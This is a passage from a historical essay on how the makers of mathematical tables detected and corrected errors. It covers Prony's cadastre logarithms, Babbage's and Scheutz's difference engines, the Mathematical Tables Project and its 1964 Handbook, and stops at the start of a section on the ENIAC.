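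Prony apparently knew that agreement could mislead. Besides the case of χ Cephei, Lardner reported in 1834 that three or more of Prony's computers, working separately, had on many occasions returned "the same numerical result, and that result wrong". Lardner gives no example and was writing some forty years later, so "many occasions" may be an exaggeration. But the story is plausible, because everyone in the office used the same procedure and often the same starting values. Prony's plan called for two computations, so a third computer was presumably brought in to settle a doubt, and if he repeated the mistake, the wrong answer would have looked more certain.

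### The logarithms of 1 to 10,000

The first 10,000 logarithms are different from the rest. The planners probably calculated them directly from formulas, to 19 decimals, and entered them without the printed forms that the computers used. They take up 81 pages in the Observatory copy and 74 in the Institut copy. Roegel compared the two copies in three places:

| Numbers | Values | Places where the copies differ | Errors |
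|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 114 | 114 | 0 | 8, the same in both copies |
| 1163 to 1401, odd numbers only | 120 | 114 | Many, often different in the two copies |
| 9896 to 10,000 | 105 | 21 | 102 in each copy |

In the last of these ranges, the copies agree on 84 values, of which 82 are wrong. Someone who checked the tables by comparing the copies would have accepted those 82 errors and queried only the 21 values on which the copies differ.

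Roegel thinks the staff compared this part of the tables badly or not at all, perhaps because they had run out of time, so it is a poor test of how well their comparison could catch errors. The errors are also tiny, and from 1 to 114 each is a single unit in the 19th decimal. If Prony wanted only 12 correct decimals here, as he did for the larger numbers, nearly all of these values are accurate enough.

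The errors are still evidence about independence. Most of the errors between 9896 and 10,000 are a few units in the last place, and nearly all make the logarithm too small. Roegel suggests that errors that consistently go in one direction may come from leaving a small term out of a formula. Two people who left out the same term would get the same wrong digits without seeing each other's work.

Three of the shared errors don't fit this explanation. Log 9918 is too small by 105 units in the last place, and log 9921 and log 9927 are each too small by 55. These look more like individual slips, and it's hard to see how both manuscripts could contain them unless they shared some of their calculations.

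Legendre took the range from 1163 to 1401 from the Observatory copy and published it, with its errors, in 1816. Prony probably had the other copy at the time. If Legendre had compared the two, he would have found that they disagreed in 114 of the 120 values. The only explanation Roegel can find is that Legendre was confident the manuscripts were identical. If so, Legendre, who was one of the mathematicians behind the tables, didn't check them because they were reputed to have been double-checked.

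### Log 1082

The most instructive error came to light because Prony's staff used their tables to correct the logarithms that Henry Briggs had published in 1624. Two of the computers, Letellier and Guyétant, compared the two sets of logarithms. Prony then drew up a list of Briggs's errors, combining 158 from Briggs's own list with 31 that Letellier and Guyétant had found.

One of the 31 was log 1082. The values are:

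- Briggs, correctly: 3.03422 72607…
- Both cadastre manuscripts: 3.03422 72608…

The mistake is in the tenth decimal, which makes it very large for a 19-decimal table. The digits after it are correct, which suggests that somebody miscopied a single figure. Roegel finds it strange that both manuscripts contain the error, given how often they differ elsewhere in this part of the tables. Letellier and Guyétant had two manuscripts that agreed with each other but not with an old book, which had a long list of known errors, and they decided that the book was wrong.

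They had other ways to check. The volumes of logarithms of sines and tangents also use log 1082, and both copies of those volumes have the right digit. A few minutes of differencing would also have shown that the fault was in the French tables. Near 1082, the fourth differences of the logarithms are about 0.000000000002, while an isolated error of 1 in the tenth decimal produces a fourth difference of about 0.0000000006, roughly 300 times larger.

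Another possible check was to add log 2 and log 541, since 1082 is twice 541. This kind of check is less reliable because the planners calculated some logarithms this way. For example, both copies have log 1253 wrong by five units in the last place. Log 2506 is exactly the sum of log 2 and that wrong value, so the check doesn't reveal the error.

Prony's list wrongly corrected Briggs in three other places. For log 1154 and log 1158, it replaced correct values with wrong ones. For log 4219, it fixed a real misprint but also replaced a correct later digit with a wrong one. Since 27 of the 31 new corrections were sound, trusting the manuscripts was usually right. But where the manuscripts were wrong, a reader who followed the list would have introduced new errors into Briggs's table.

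### Lefort's audit and Sang's objection

The tables never went on sale. The printer, Firmin Didot, had typeset about 500 pages by the end of 1795, when he stopped because the collapse of the paper currency had lost him a lot of money. Peaucelle suspects the money trouble was also an excuse, because Prony did not yet have figures fit to print. A plan for Britain and France to share the cost failed in 1824. Sang later repeated a rumour that the British commissioners had doubted the calculations, but Roegel found no sign of this in the French minutes. He thinks the cost and the use of decimal degrees are more likely reasons for the failure.

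The tables had no printed edition, so very few readers could find their mistakes. The office that made them also lost some of its computers to the Bureau des longitudes, where they went to work on astronomical tables. The government cut the cadastre staff by about half in 1797 and abolished the office in 1802. A few table makers compared their own figures with the manuscripts, but nobody published a serious analysis until 1858.

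Francisque Lefort, an engineer, did that analysis. He spent several months with the Observatory copy, traced the other to Prony's heirs and persuaded them to give it to the Institut. He also found the four false charges against Briggs. Lefort could not recompute the tables, so he compared the logarithms of whole numbers with those in older books. He had little to compare the trigonometric tables with, because the other extensive tables used the old degrees. Roegel considers Lefort's account biased because it relied heavily on Prony's description of the methods, which doesn't always match what is on the pages.

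Lefort's audit also missed errors that a full comparison of the copies would have caught. While preparing a shortened edition, published in 1891, the French army's geographical service found wrong digits in the Observatory copy, in the logarithms of 72,587 and 78,447. The Institut copy has neither error.

Lefort also used the cadastre tables to look for mistakes in Vlacq's ten-decimal logarithms, and this is where Sang had his strongest objection. The three values for log 26,188 are:

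- True value: 4.41810 23322 4996
- Cadastre tables: 4.41810 23322 5014
- Vlacq, to ten decimals: 4.41810 23322

The cadastre value rounds up to 4.41810 23323, so Lefort concluded that Vlacq was wrong. But the true value rounds down, so Vlacq was right.

The cadastre value is off by 18 units in the 14th decimal, within the 50 that Prony's standard allowed. But tables that met this standard were not always accurate enough to settle Vlacq's tenth decimal. In about one entry in a hundred, the last four digits fall between 4950 and 5050, and an error within Prony's limit can change which way the entry rounds. Sang listed seven numbers, including 26,188, whose logarithms in the cadastre tables round to the wrong tenth digit. He could tell because he had calculated logarithms to 28 decimals himself.

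Sang's wider complaint was that the cadastre tables had "barred the way" to better ones. He wrote that no private person would think of repeating work that everyone believed had already been done so well. Sang and his daughters did compute more extensive tables, but those also stayed in manuscript.

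## The difference engines: the first machine-made tables and who checked them

Charles Babbage wanted to replace human computers like Prony's with a machine that would do their additions and set the results in type. The idea went back to 1821, when he and John Herschel were working as comparers. In the best-known version of the story, Babbage exclaimed that he wished steam had done the calculations. Swade notes that Babbage told the story at least three times and gave himself more credit with each retelling.

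Babbage never finished a full-sized version of his difference engine. Georg Scheutz, a Swedish publisher, and his son Edvard completed an engine in 1853 that produced the first tables both calculated and typeset by machine. The British government later bought a second Scheutz engine for the office that registered births and deaths, and the office found that the machine still needed a lot of checking.

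### How a difference engine builds a table

Differencing takes a finished table apart by subtraction, and a difference engine reverses the process. Lardner's example was the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on), whose fourth differences are always 24. The operator sets five rows of numbered wheels to the first entry and its four differences, which are 1, 15, 50, 60 and 24. The machine adds each row to the one above it, giving 16, 65, 110, 84 and 24. The next round gives 81, 175, 194, 108 and 24. The first number in each set is the next entry in the table.

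Each entry builds on the one before, so a mistake in the settings spreads. Suppose the operator is making a table of fourth powers and sets the second difference to 51 instead of 50. The third entry comes out as 82 instead of 81, the fourth as 259 instead of 256, and the fiftieth is too large by 1,176. The fourth differences of this faulty table are still all 24, so differencing would not reveal the mistake. Calculating 50⁴ separately would reveal it, because the answer is 6,250,000 and the machine would show 6,251,176.

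Fourth powers are an easy case because their fourth differences never change. For most useful functions, the differences stay nearly constant only for a stretch of the table. Somebody then has to work out new differences and reset the wheels, and could get one wrong each time.

### Babbage's case in 1822

In his open letter to Humphry Davy, Babbage proposed a machine that would remove errors at every stage between the formula and the printed page. It would do the arithmetic and set the type, so nobody would have to copy out the results or typeset them by hand.

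Babbage also anticipated errors in the printing. The engine would draw its type from ten boxes, one for each digit, with about 3,000 pieces in each. A person filling the boxes might drop a 2 among the 7s, so Babbage devised a test that would find any misplaced piece in less than half an hour. He had a similar device to stop type from falling out of a finished page. *Charles Babbage And the Engines of Perfection* quotes him telling the Astronomical Society that there would not "exist the possibility of error in any printed copy".

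Babbage's small model could not print. In one trial, a friend wrote down the numbers as they appeared. In another, the model produced 44 digits a minute, a speed Babbage thought few writers could keep up for hours. A fast machine without a printer would have given people more to copy and more chances to miscopy.

Babbage's main evidence about misprints was a copy of the French Board of Longitude's tables of the sun and moon. A friend had corrected more than 500 errors in it, most of them apparently the printer's, and Babbage and the friend found another on the fourth page they opened. Babbage was discussing such errors when he warned that independent computers who use the same tables will agree in the same errors. An engine could help by producing tables with fewer errors. But people had to calculate its starting values, and if they took those from a faulty table, the engine would carry the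 error into its results.

The proposal would also have changed who did the checking. Babbage thought an engine could cut Prony's staff from 96 people to 12, though 96 was probably well above the real number. The cut would have removed the computers who did the additions, and with them the double computation that Prony relied on. Babbage proposed instead to compare the last number on each page with a value calculated beforehand. He also suggested spacing the starting values three or four times further apart than Prony's interval of 200 entries, since the extra additions would add almost no work for the machine. If people used those values as the check, one comparison would have to cover 600 or 800 entries.

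Babbage's check of the last number on the page usually catches arithmetic errors, because a slip in one of the rows usually spoils every later entry. It does not catch a printing error in an earlier entry. If the machine calculates a number correctly but prints a wrong digit, the next entry is unaffected and the last number will still agree. The accuracy of the other printed digits therefore depended on the mechanism that set them.

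If the last number disagreed, Babbage would have run the whole page again, taking a few hours of the machine's time, rather than look for the cause. A rerun would correct a chance slip but not a wrong starting value, and a worn part might fail in the same place twice.

Babbage did not assume that a machine would be accurate, and his design for Difference Engine No. 2, from the late 1840s, included a safeguard against wheels slipping out of position. At set points in the cycle, a wedge enters between the teeth of each number wheel. If a wheel is slightly out of position, the wedge pushes it back, but if it is out by more than 2¼ degrees, the wedge hits a tooth and the whole engine jams. Babbage said such an engine would "calculate rightly or not at all". The claim covers slipping wheels but not operator errors, because a wheel set to the wrong digit is still aligned and the wedge will lock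 it there.

### What careful checking took in 1827

Babbage published his own table of logarithms in 1827, and people did all the checking. That year he also published a short paper on the six errors that many tables had inherited from Vlacq. Campbell-Kelly explains that Babbage saw nothing wrong with building a new table from old ones, provided the maker corrected them. He objected to blind copying, and the six errors were a good way to detect it, since a table that contained all of them had almost certainly descended from Vlacq's. Of the tables searched, only Vega's and the later printings of Callet's were free of them. For his own table, Babbage gave Callet's to the printer and checked the result against Vega's.

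The proofs went through nine readings. The first three compared them with a corrected copy of Callet and with the tables of Hutton and Vega. After the printer made corrections, a fourth reading used Vega up to 100,000 and Callet for the last 8,000 numbers, and a fifth used a table by Briggs for the first 20,000. The printer then cast the plates. Readers compared proofs from the plates with Vega up to 47,500, with all of Gardiner's table, and with all of Taylor's. Finally, different readers repeated the comparison with Taylor. Altogether this comes to roughly 800,000 comparisons between printed logarithms, for a book of about 200 pages.

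Thomas Colby wanted 250 copies of Babbage's tables for the official survey of Ireland, which he was about to begin. He supervised the proofreading in the summer of 1826 while Babbage was in Paris. The printer went bankrupt, the work moved to another firm, and Colby had to leave for Ireland. He admitted skimping the proofreading, especially towards the end of the book, and did some of his work in a tent on a stormy mountain. Because the survey needed the tables, the new firm printed them before the proofreaders had finished, and the first edition included a list of eight errors.

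A century later, James Henderson reported many errors in Babbage's logarithms of numbers above 100,000. A 1962 index of mathematical tables followed this up with a comparison of Babbage's table and a German one from 1910, which found two serious errors and 450 errors of one unit in the last digit. The index advised readers to use the German table above 100,000, but still called Babbage's table one of the most accurate ever printed.

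Colby's haste may be only part of the explanation. For the last 8,000 numbers, the fourth reading compared the proofs with Callet's table, from which the printer had set them. That reading could catch typesetting errors but not Callet's own mistakes, and Callet had been careless about rounding the last figure.

### Lardner's campaign

Work on Babbage's government-funded engine stopped in 1833, after a dispute with his engineer, with only about a seventh of the calculating section assembled. In an article the following year, Lardner reported that, besides the 3,700 acknowledged errors in forty volumes, one person had found more than a thousand errors in the first edition of a set of navigation tables published by the Board of Longitude. Another of the Board's publications came with seven pages of corrections, listing more than 1,100 errors, and these corrections also contained errors.

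Lardner's best example concerned Taylor's logarithms. The *Nautical Almanac* for 1832 listed nineteen corrections to them. The next year's almanac corrected one item on that list, the cosine of an angle, but gave the angle as 14° 18′ 2″ instead of 14° 18′ 3″, so the almanac for 1836 would have to correct it again. Lardner concluded that only producing tables mechanically could make such errors impossible. But the almanac's staff made these mistakes in a list of corrections, which someone would still have had to write and proofread even if Babbage's engine had been running.

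Lardner's count of 3,700 acknowledged errors is also evidence of how much checking people did, since somebody had found each error and a publisher had admitted it. Lardner took the errors as a sign that many more were still hidden, which is plausible, but we can't tell how many from the count alone.

Swade argues that Lardner made errors in tables much more central to the case for the engine than Babbage had. Babbage wrote five papers about the engine in 1822, and four were mainly about mathematics, such as using the machine to solve equations that had no known method of solution. The exception was the letter to Davy, which he wrote to win wider support. Lardner lectured on the engine in northern England early in 1834, and the societies that hosted him objected that the subject was too hard for their audiences. He therefore cut the mathematics and dwelt on the scandal of faulty tables, then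 wrote up the lectures as his article. In Swade's view this did Babbage lasting harm, because it invited experts to judge the engine on whether table makers needed it, and leading astronomers said they didn't.

Swade makes a good case that preventing errors was not Babbage's only or main interest. But it was more than a selling point, because Babbage put a great deal of effort into the typesetting mechanism, which was essential for printing accurate tables and would have been of little use for exploring mathematics.

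### The first Scheutz engine

Georg Scheutz learned about the difference engine from Babbage's writings and studied it further in Lardner's article. Edvard was sixteen when he started building a metal model in 1837. According to Merzbach's *Georg Scheutz and the First Printing Calculator* (1977), the finished engine handled 15-digit numbers and four orders of differences. It stamped the first eight digits of each result into a strip of papier-mâché, from which a printer could cast a metal plate.

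Experts disagreed about the machine. A Royal Society committee reported in 1855 that it could calculate and print faster than a good compositor could set type, and without risk of error. Urbain Leverrier, who directed the Paris Observatory and had the machine there for testing, thought it left too much work to the operator and that a well-organised team of human computers was at least as efficient.

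The Dudley Observatory in Albany, New York, bought the engine for £1,000. It arrived in 1857 with some drawings and a letter from Edvard Scheutz, but no proper instructions. The observatory's director, Benjamin Gould, derived the formulas and had his assistants run the machine. In 1858 they used it to calculate tables of the orbit of Mars for the American *Nautical Almanac*. Gould found that the algebra needed to prepare the machine's input took as much time and thought as maintaining its mechanism.

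The machine also made occasional errors in calculation, probably because one of the catches that turned the wheels had failed, and it sometimes misprinted a result. An error was easy to correct once somebody had noticed it, but nobody found a way to stop the catches from failing. Although the machine was supposed to get both the arithmetic and the printing right, the operators had to watch for errors in each.

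Joseph Winlock, the head of the American almanac, called the engine a triumph of ingenuity but was not satisfied that it could compute any considerable part of the almanac more cheaply than people could. He was judging from a short trial and had not yet received Gould's full report. The observatory's trustees had dismissed Gould that July in a quarrel over control of it, and the machine did little work afterwards.

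### The English Life Table

The second engine had a longer trial. William Farr, the statistician at the General Register Office in London, was preparing a new life table, which shows how many people out of a given number born will still be alive at each age. The table drew on records of nearly 6.5 million deaths, and the book it appeared in also gave annuity values for many combinations of age and sex. At Farr's urging, the government ordered a Scheutz engine for £1,200 from the London engineers Bryan Donkin and Company, who delivered it in 1859.

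Farr described the machine in an appendix to *English Life Table* (1864). In a passage reprinted in History of Information's *William Farr Publishes the First Instances of a Printing Calculator*, he wrote that it "required incessant attention". The operators had to insert new differences at the right points in each series, check the results and fix the mechanism when it went out of order. Parts sometimes slipped and caused errors, which the operators had to correct before resetting the parts. Farr thought the machine had met his expectations and was in some respects close to infallible, but only "in very skilful hands".

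The machine set relatively little of the book:

| How the pages of tables were set | Pages | Share of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely by the machine | 28 | 5% |
| Partly by the machine | 216 | 36% |
| Entirely by hand | 356 | 59% |

Her Majesty's Stationery Office, which printed the book, estimated that setting every page by machine would have cost only 10 per cent less than ordinary typesetting. Donkin's firm lost £615 building the engine and found no other buyers.

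History of Information attributes the disappointing results partly to the absence of Babbage's security mechanisms. When a wheel slipped in the Scheutz engine, nothing forced the machine to stop, so it could go on stamping wrong figures until somebody noticed. Wilkes is kinder, and says that both Scheutz engines performed as intended but failed to transform table making. These judgements are compatible, because the engine did produce usable tables, but only with constant attention from skilled people.

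It is unclear who checked the engine's work in London. The engine stood in Farr's office at Somerset House, and Farr mentioned its operators but described no separate checkers. In Albany, the operators seem to have watched for the machine's errors themselves. If the London office worked the same way, its checking was less independent than the *Nautical Almanac*'s had been under Maskelyne, where the comparer had not computed either set of figures. An operator who misunderstood how to work out the differences could easily have repeated the mistake when checking the results.

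Farr knew that outsiders had no good way to judge such machines. When Babbage wanted the engine included in the 1862 International Exhibition in London, Farr refused to move it. *Ideas Embodied in Metal* (2019) quotes his remark that many beautiful machines in exhibitions were of no practical use, and his question of how a spectator could know whether they would "execute genuine work at all". He thought only real work would show how the machine compared with people on errors and cost.

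On the 28 pages that the engine set by itself, nobody had to copy out the results or compose them in type, which removed two old sources of error. On the 216 mixed pages, compositors still had to set the remaining figures, and somebody had to proofread them. People also had to choose the formulas, calculate the starting values and set the wheels for every run. Babbage's locks would have made the engine jam when parts slipped, instead of letting an error go unnoticed, but an operator would then have had to find the fault and work out which settings to restore.

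The General Register Office soon went back to human computers, who used logarithms until the office adopted calculating machines in 1911. The office therefore still had people who could do the calculations without the engine.

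## The Mathematical Tables Project: checking by hundreds of people

In 1938, when Comrie's old office was already using accounting machines, the American government set up the Mathematical Tables Project, a computing office in New York that did much of its work with pencil and paper. The Works Progress Administration (WPA), which created jobs for the unemployed during the Depression, wanted to employ as many people as possible and was in no hurry for results. The project had about 450 staff at its peak and was then the largest computing organisation in the world, according to *Prehistory*, a short history by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It produced 37 volumes of tables.

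Arnold Lowan, who taught mathematics and physics, directed the project. He recruited its chief mathematician, Gertrude Blanch, from his evening class on relativity. Blanch had a doctorate from Cornell but was keeping the books for a hat business. The historian David Alan Grier explains in *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, an article for the Mathematical Association of America, that established mathematicians would not risk their reputations on relief work.

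Blanch had about a dozen mathematicians, or one for nearly 40 computers. Grier says in Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2005) that some of the computers did not grasp negative numbers and most did not understand division. They could check an addition, but few could tell whether the calculation called for it.

### How the office checked its work

Blanch's assistants searched New York's libraries for ways to calculate each function. Her planning committee broke the chosen method into single steps and laid them out on worksheets. Most of the computers only added. Smaller groups subtracted or multiplied by one digit, and one or two people did long division. To avoid explaining negative numbers, the planners had everyone write positive numbers in black pencil and negative ones in red. The adders could read on a wall sign that black plus black makes black and red plus red makes red. If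 a sum mixed the colours, they handed the sheet to another group.

Rankin writes in *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project* that workers could use the worksheets to check one another's figures before floor supervisors and finally Blanch reviewed them. Ida Rhodes, a mathematician who helped with the checking, had also worked as a nurse and spent most of the day looking after colleagues with tuberculosis, epilepsy and other conditions. She recalled that she and Blanch started their own work after everybody else had gone home in the evening.

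A separate group of human computers checked finished calculations for errors, according to the US National Security Agency's *The Mathematical Tables Project*. Accounts differ on how many of the computers had machines. Half worked with pencil and paper in 1940, according to a book review in The Christian Science Monitor, while NIST describes a small number of second-hand adding machines that only the project's leaders used, to calculate starting values and verify results. If NIST's account is right, the project reserved its adding machines for the two jobs where a mistake would do the most damage.

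Blanch did not think computing every number two or three times was enough because, as Grier writes, she soon ran into the problem of shared errors. The worksheets made this problem worse by leaving the computers no choice of technique. She therefore had them difference the tables as well. Differencing did not catch smooth errors from a faulty worksheet, so the planners also needed to compare their results with something from outside the project.

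### The natural logarithms of 1941

The project's table gives natural logarithms (base e, about 2.718) to 16 decimal places and fills four volumes. Two cover the whole numbers up to 99,999, and two cover decimals up to 10 in steps of 0.0001. *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)* (Roegel, 2017) describes how the staff made and checked the volumes.

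They started from someone else's table. Isaac Wolfram, a Dutch artillery officer, had spent six years calculating natural logarithms to 48 places, which appeared in print in 1778. The project took its logarithms of small numbers, and of primes up to 10,009, from a 1794 reprint. For other composite numbers, the computers added the logarithms of the factors. For a larger prime n, they used the numbers on either side of it:

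ln n = ½ [ln(n − 1) + ln(n + 1)] + 1/(2n² − 1) + terms too small to matter.

The first prime whose logarithm the computers had to calculate was 10,037. Its neighbours are 10,036, which is 2 × 2 × 13 × 193, and 10,038, which is 2 × 3 × 7 × 239, so the logarithms of both can be worked out from Wolfram's table. The computers averaged the two logarithms and added about 0.000000004963.

Differencing works unusually well on a table made this way. An error in the logarithm of 193 would affect every multiple of 193, but those entries are far apart, so each would stand out from its neighbours. Differencing would miss only a smooth error, such as one caused by multiplying every logarithm by the same slightly wrong constant.

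The staff worked to 20 places, differenced the results, rounded them to 16 places and differenced them again. The four extra places largely avoided the problem that Sang had found in the French tables, where small errors changed the rounding. Roegel expects occasional errors of one unit in the 20th place, but an error that small changes the 16th place in only about 1 case in 10,000.

Two further checks used sums of ten logarithms. The staff had made the last two volumes by subtracting 4 ln 10 from each logarithm in the first two, so the sum of any ten logarithms in the first two volumes had to exceed the sum of the matching ten by exactly 40 ln 10. This would catch a slip in the subtraction but not a wrong logarithm in the first two volumes, because both sums would contain the same error.

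The other check was more independent, because it used a table that the project had not made. The staff added decimal logarithms from Thompson's *Logarithmetica Britannica* in groups of ten, multiplied each sum by ln 10 and compared the result with the sum of their own logarithms. Adding first meant about 8,000 multiplications instead of 80,000. They found no errors in either table. The check would also have exposed a wrong constant that affected the whole table, unless the ln 10 they multiplied by contained the same mistake. It left out the numbers from 20,000 to 30,000, which Thompson had not yet published.

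The project also compared its results with Wolfram's and found 13 of his values wrong. Roegel thinks most or all of these were misprints. One of the 13 was the logarithm of 829, which is prime, so an uncorrected error there could have spread to all 120 multiples of 829 in the first two volumes.

### The errors that readers found

According to NSA, "few, if any, errors" ever turned up in the project's books. This claim can be tested against the errata columns of the National Research Council's *Mathematical Tables and other Aids to Computation* (1943), a quarterly journal that printed corrections from readers. Three of these columns, from 1943, 1947 and 1953, list two errors in the project's tables.

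One error is in the fourth volume of the natural logarithms. Twelve years after the book appeared, Yvonne Settle of the Midwest Research Institute in Kansas City reported in the 1953 *Mathematical Tables—Errata* that a line on page 484 is labelled 9.2834 instead of 9.8234. The logarithm needed no correction, so checking the logarithms could not have caught the mistake. Only proofreading could have caught it, and it should have been easy to see because the labels go up by 0.0001 from line to line. Roegel does not describe how the project proofread its tables.

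The other error was more serious. J. A. Macdonald, a reader in Australia, pointed out in the 1947 *Mathematical Tables—Errata* that the project's 1943 table gives the tangent of 1.5708 as −27,224.18084. The correct value is −272,241.80841, so the decimal point is one place too far left. Differencing is little help here because the tangents change too abruptly. Those of 1.5707, 1.5708 and 1.5709 are about 10,381, −272,242 and −9,646, so their differences have no regular pattern that would reveal an error. Multiplying the tangent by the cotangent would have caught the mistake, because the product should be 1 and the misprinted value gives 0.1.

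The probability tables that the project published in 1942 also contained errors, and the National Bureau of Standards reissued them "with corrections" as *Applied mathematics series, 23*.

So the project's tables did contain errors, but "few" may well be right, since the same columns list far more in some other tables. A Soviet table of Bessel functions had about forty wrong values, plus three dozen that were out by one unit in the last place. The 1943 *Mathematical Tables—Errata* reports that an American observatory found 2,892 errors when it used punched cards to recompute much of a navigation table for sailors and pilots. Only 203 were larger than one unit, but the worst could in theory have put a navigator's position out by 4.4 nautical miles.

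Three columns are a small sample, however, and an error reached the journal only if somebody noticed it. Both errors in the project's tables were easy to see once a reader looked at the right line. A wrong digit in the middle of a 16-place logarithm is much harder to notice, and most users would never have needed that many places. The comparison with Thompson is therefore better evidence of the logarithms' accuracy than the lack of complaints.

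### A journal for other people's mistakes

The journal's editor, Raymond Clare Archibald, wanted it to be a clearing-house for information about tables. In *Introductory*, Archibald (1943) explained that each correction would have a number so that later writers could refer to it. An entry gave the wrong digits, the right ones and usually the name of the person who had found the error. The journal also had a section for queries, and one for unpublished tables, partly to save people from computing the same thing twice.

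Publishing corrections was useful because those kept privately got lost. In 1947, Alexander Katz of Jerusalem reported a wrong digit in one of Brandenburg's cotangents. Comrie, who helped to edit the journal, replied that he had it marked in his copy of the 1923 edition. Brandenburg's long 1927 list of corrections omitted the error, and it remained in the 1931 edition. Brandenburg listed the error in 1932, then repeated it in a new table the same year. Comrie's own proofreaders missed it when they examined that table.

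Contributors also studied errors to work out how a table had been made. In 1943 one of them critically examined Earle Buckingham's tables for gear designers, which did not explain their sources or how they had been checked. Buckingham had not answered letters asking for an explanation. The worst section converts degrees to radians. Whoever computed it had used a rounded value for one degree, so the error grew steadily and reached about 4.5 units in the last place at 18 degrees. The contributor concluded that the human computer had noticed the discrepancy there and hidden it by raising the last four values by 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. The human computer then continued with the same rounded value.

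Spreading the correction over four entries made it much harder to detect. A sudden change of 4 units would have shown up in the differences, but four steps, each 1 unit too large, look like ordinary rounding. Differencing therefore works less well when the table's maker knows about the check and adjusts the figures to pass it. The contributor could still expose the error by comparing the entry for 45 degrees with π/4.

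The National Research Council published the journal under its original name until 1959. It became *Mathematics of Computation* in 1960, as methods of computing replaced tables as its main subject. It is unclear how long the errata remained a regular column, but the journal was still publishing some in 2012. *Table Errata for Magnus, Oberhettinger & Soni (1966)* (Cohl, 2012) corrects a book of formulas, which readers still needed to be right even though a computer could now work out the values.

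### After the relief money

The WPA stopped funding the project in early 1943. Lowan kept a smaller office going with war work, including radio navigation tables, ballistics, plans for clearing minefields by bombing, and calculations for the Manhattan Project. For secret work, Blanch removed the units, the physical description and anything else that might help the staff guess what they were computing. This also took away an informal check, because staff who did not know that a number was a distance or a speed could not notice that it was absurd. Differencing still worked because it used only the numbers.

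After the war the Navy paid for the project, but automatic computers were starting to compete with it. The project was also adopting machines. By 1947 it had used IBM equipment to compute a table of the areas and circumferences of circles for the Navy and to prepare the manuscript. The next year Blanch contributed a paper on differencing with an accounting machine to an IBM forum, so the project's main check was being mechanized too.

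In 1947 or 1948 (accounts differ) the project moved to Washington and became the Computation Laboratory of the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST. Lowan and Blanch did not go with it. Lowan joined the faculty of Yeshiva University in New York, and Blanch went to Los Angeles to run the computing office of the Bureau's new Institute for Numerical Analysis. Numerical analysis is the study of methods of calculation and their errors. Blanch later worked for a computer manufacturer and then at an Air Force laboratory (Grier 1997, *Gertrude Blanch of the Mathematical Tables Project*).

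It is unclear how many of the staff made a similar move. The volumes of natural logarithms list ten technical staff, and at least three of them, Blanch, Rhodes and Milton Abramowitz, went on to numerical analysis or programming. Rhodes was a pioneer programmer and stayed with the Bureau until 1964, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Ida Rhodes (Hadassah Itzkowitz)*. Abramowitz became chief of the Computation Laboratory.

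These three were mathematicians, and much less is known about the hundreds of people who did the arithmetic. Some joined the Navy's Hydrographic Office and others a wartime research office, where they went on producing tables. The project offered lunchtime seminars where computers could learn more mathematics. But someone who had only added black and red numbers would have needed much more training to write a program or judge whether its method was sound.

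### The 1964 Handbook

In 1954 a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called for a handbook for the "occasional computer", a person who sometimes had to calculate by hand. Abramowitz led the work until he died in 1958. Irene Stegun, another veteran of the project, took over, and the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions* came out in June 1964. A NIST history of the book by Ronald Boisvert and Daniel Lozier, also titled *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, puts government sales at more than 150,000 copies and commercial sales at three to six times that.

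Grier writes in the MAA article that the project trained both editors and most of the authors. "Most" looks too high. Abramowitz, Stegun, Blanch and Lowan wrote seven of the 29 chapters, and many of the other authors worked at universities, among them J. C. P. Miller at Cambridge, who had written on checking by differences. Some of the lesser-known authors at the Bureau may have trained at the project, but it would take quite a few of them to make a majority.

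Lozier (1997), in *Toward a Revised NBS Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, explains that most of the handbook's tables contain data from earlier publications, which the Bureau verified and supplemented with its own computations. In a history written with Boisvert, Lozier adds that people had generated most of the tables by hand on desk calculators, although the Bureau already had an electronic computer. The two accounts are compatible if the data in the earlier publications was also largely computed by hand. Neither account gives the share of values that the Bureau recomputed, and it could have verified a table without recomputing all of it.

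The answers in the chapter on combinatorial analysis, which deals with counting arrangements, are whole numbers that can be too long for a computer to store in the usual way without losing digits. Morris Newman solved this with a newer method, which calculates only the remainders that the answer leaves when divided by several small primes, and then combines them to find the answer. For example, 23 is the only number below 105 that leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7. The method involves no rounding, so the result is exact. The Bureau used it to compute and check tables in this chapter.

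A committee of leading mathematicians supervised the handbook, but Lozier writes that the project did not include independent validation. For the planned successor, he wanted people other than the authors to review every chapter. Readers of the original did some of this checking after publication. Fettis (1969) and Longman (1983) each published corrections in *Mathematics of Computation* under the title *Table errata*, Longman's 19 years after the handbook came out.

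By the 1990s people were also using the handbook's tables to test software, but Lozier found that the tables had too few digits and covered too narrow a range for this. Programs could produce much longer tables, but he thought their reliability was still "open to question". He planned to write a new library of programs with strict limits on their errors and use it to generate the tables.

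## The first electronic computers: checking moves into the machine

During the Second World War the American army employed about 200 human computers to prepare tables for aiming guns and bombs. Its Ballistic Research Laboratory (BRL) at Aberdeen, Maryland, could not produce the tables fast enough. In 1943 the army hired the University of Pennsylvania to build an electronic calculating machine, the ENIAC, and J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly led the design. The machine was complete by the end of 1945 and produced results much faster than people could check them.

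### A trajectory in thirty seconds

A gun crew used a firing table to find the angle for a given distance, with allowances for wind and temperature. To make one, human computers worked out the paths of many shells, step by step. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed*, one trajectory took 12 hours with a desk calculator and 30 seconds on the ENIAC. Other accounts put the hand calculation at 20 hours.

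Double computation had always roughly doubled the work, but repeating the ENIAC's work by hand would have taken 1,440 times as long as the machine did, even at the lower figure. The ENIAC could calculate 960 trajectories in eight uninterrupted hours. All 200 of the army's human computers, working eight hours a day, would have needed more than seven days to repeat them. Setting up problems and repairing faults took a lot of the machine's time, but not nearly enough to close that gap.

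Some of the new problems had no hand calculation to compare with. In *Description of the ENIAC and Comments on Electronic Digital Computing Machines*, Eckert, Mauchly and colleagues (1945) give the example of air pressure on the nose of a supersonic shell. Each solution needed about 90 multiplications at each of 1,000 points, and the laboratory would want about 250 solutions, or 22.5 million multiplications. They expected the ENIAC to take about 125 hours, most of it spent punching results onto cards. An electromechanical machine would have needed about 8,000 hours, so without the ENIAC the laboratory would have used a wind tunnel.

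### Test cases and test problems

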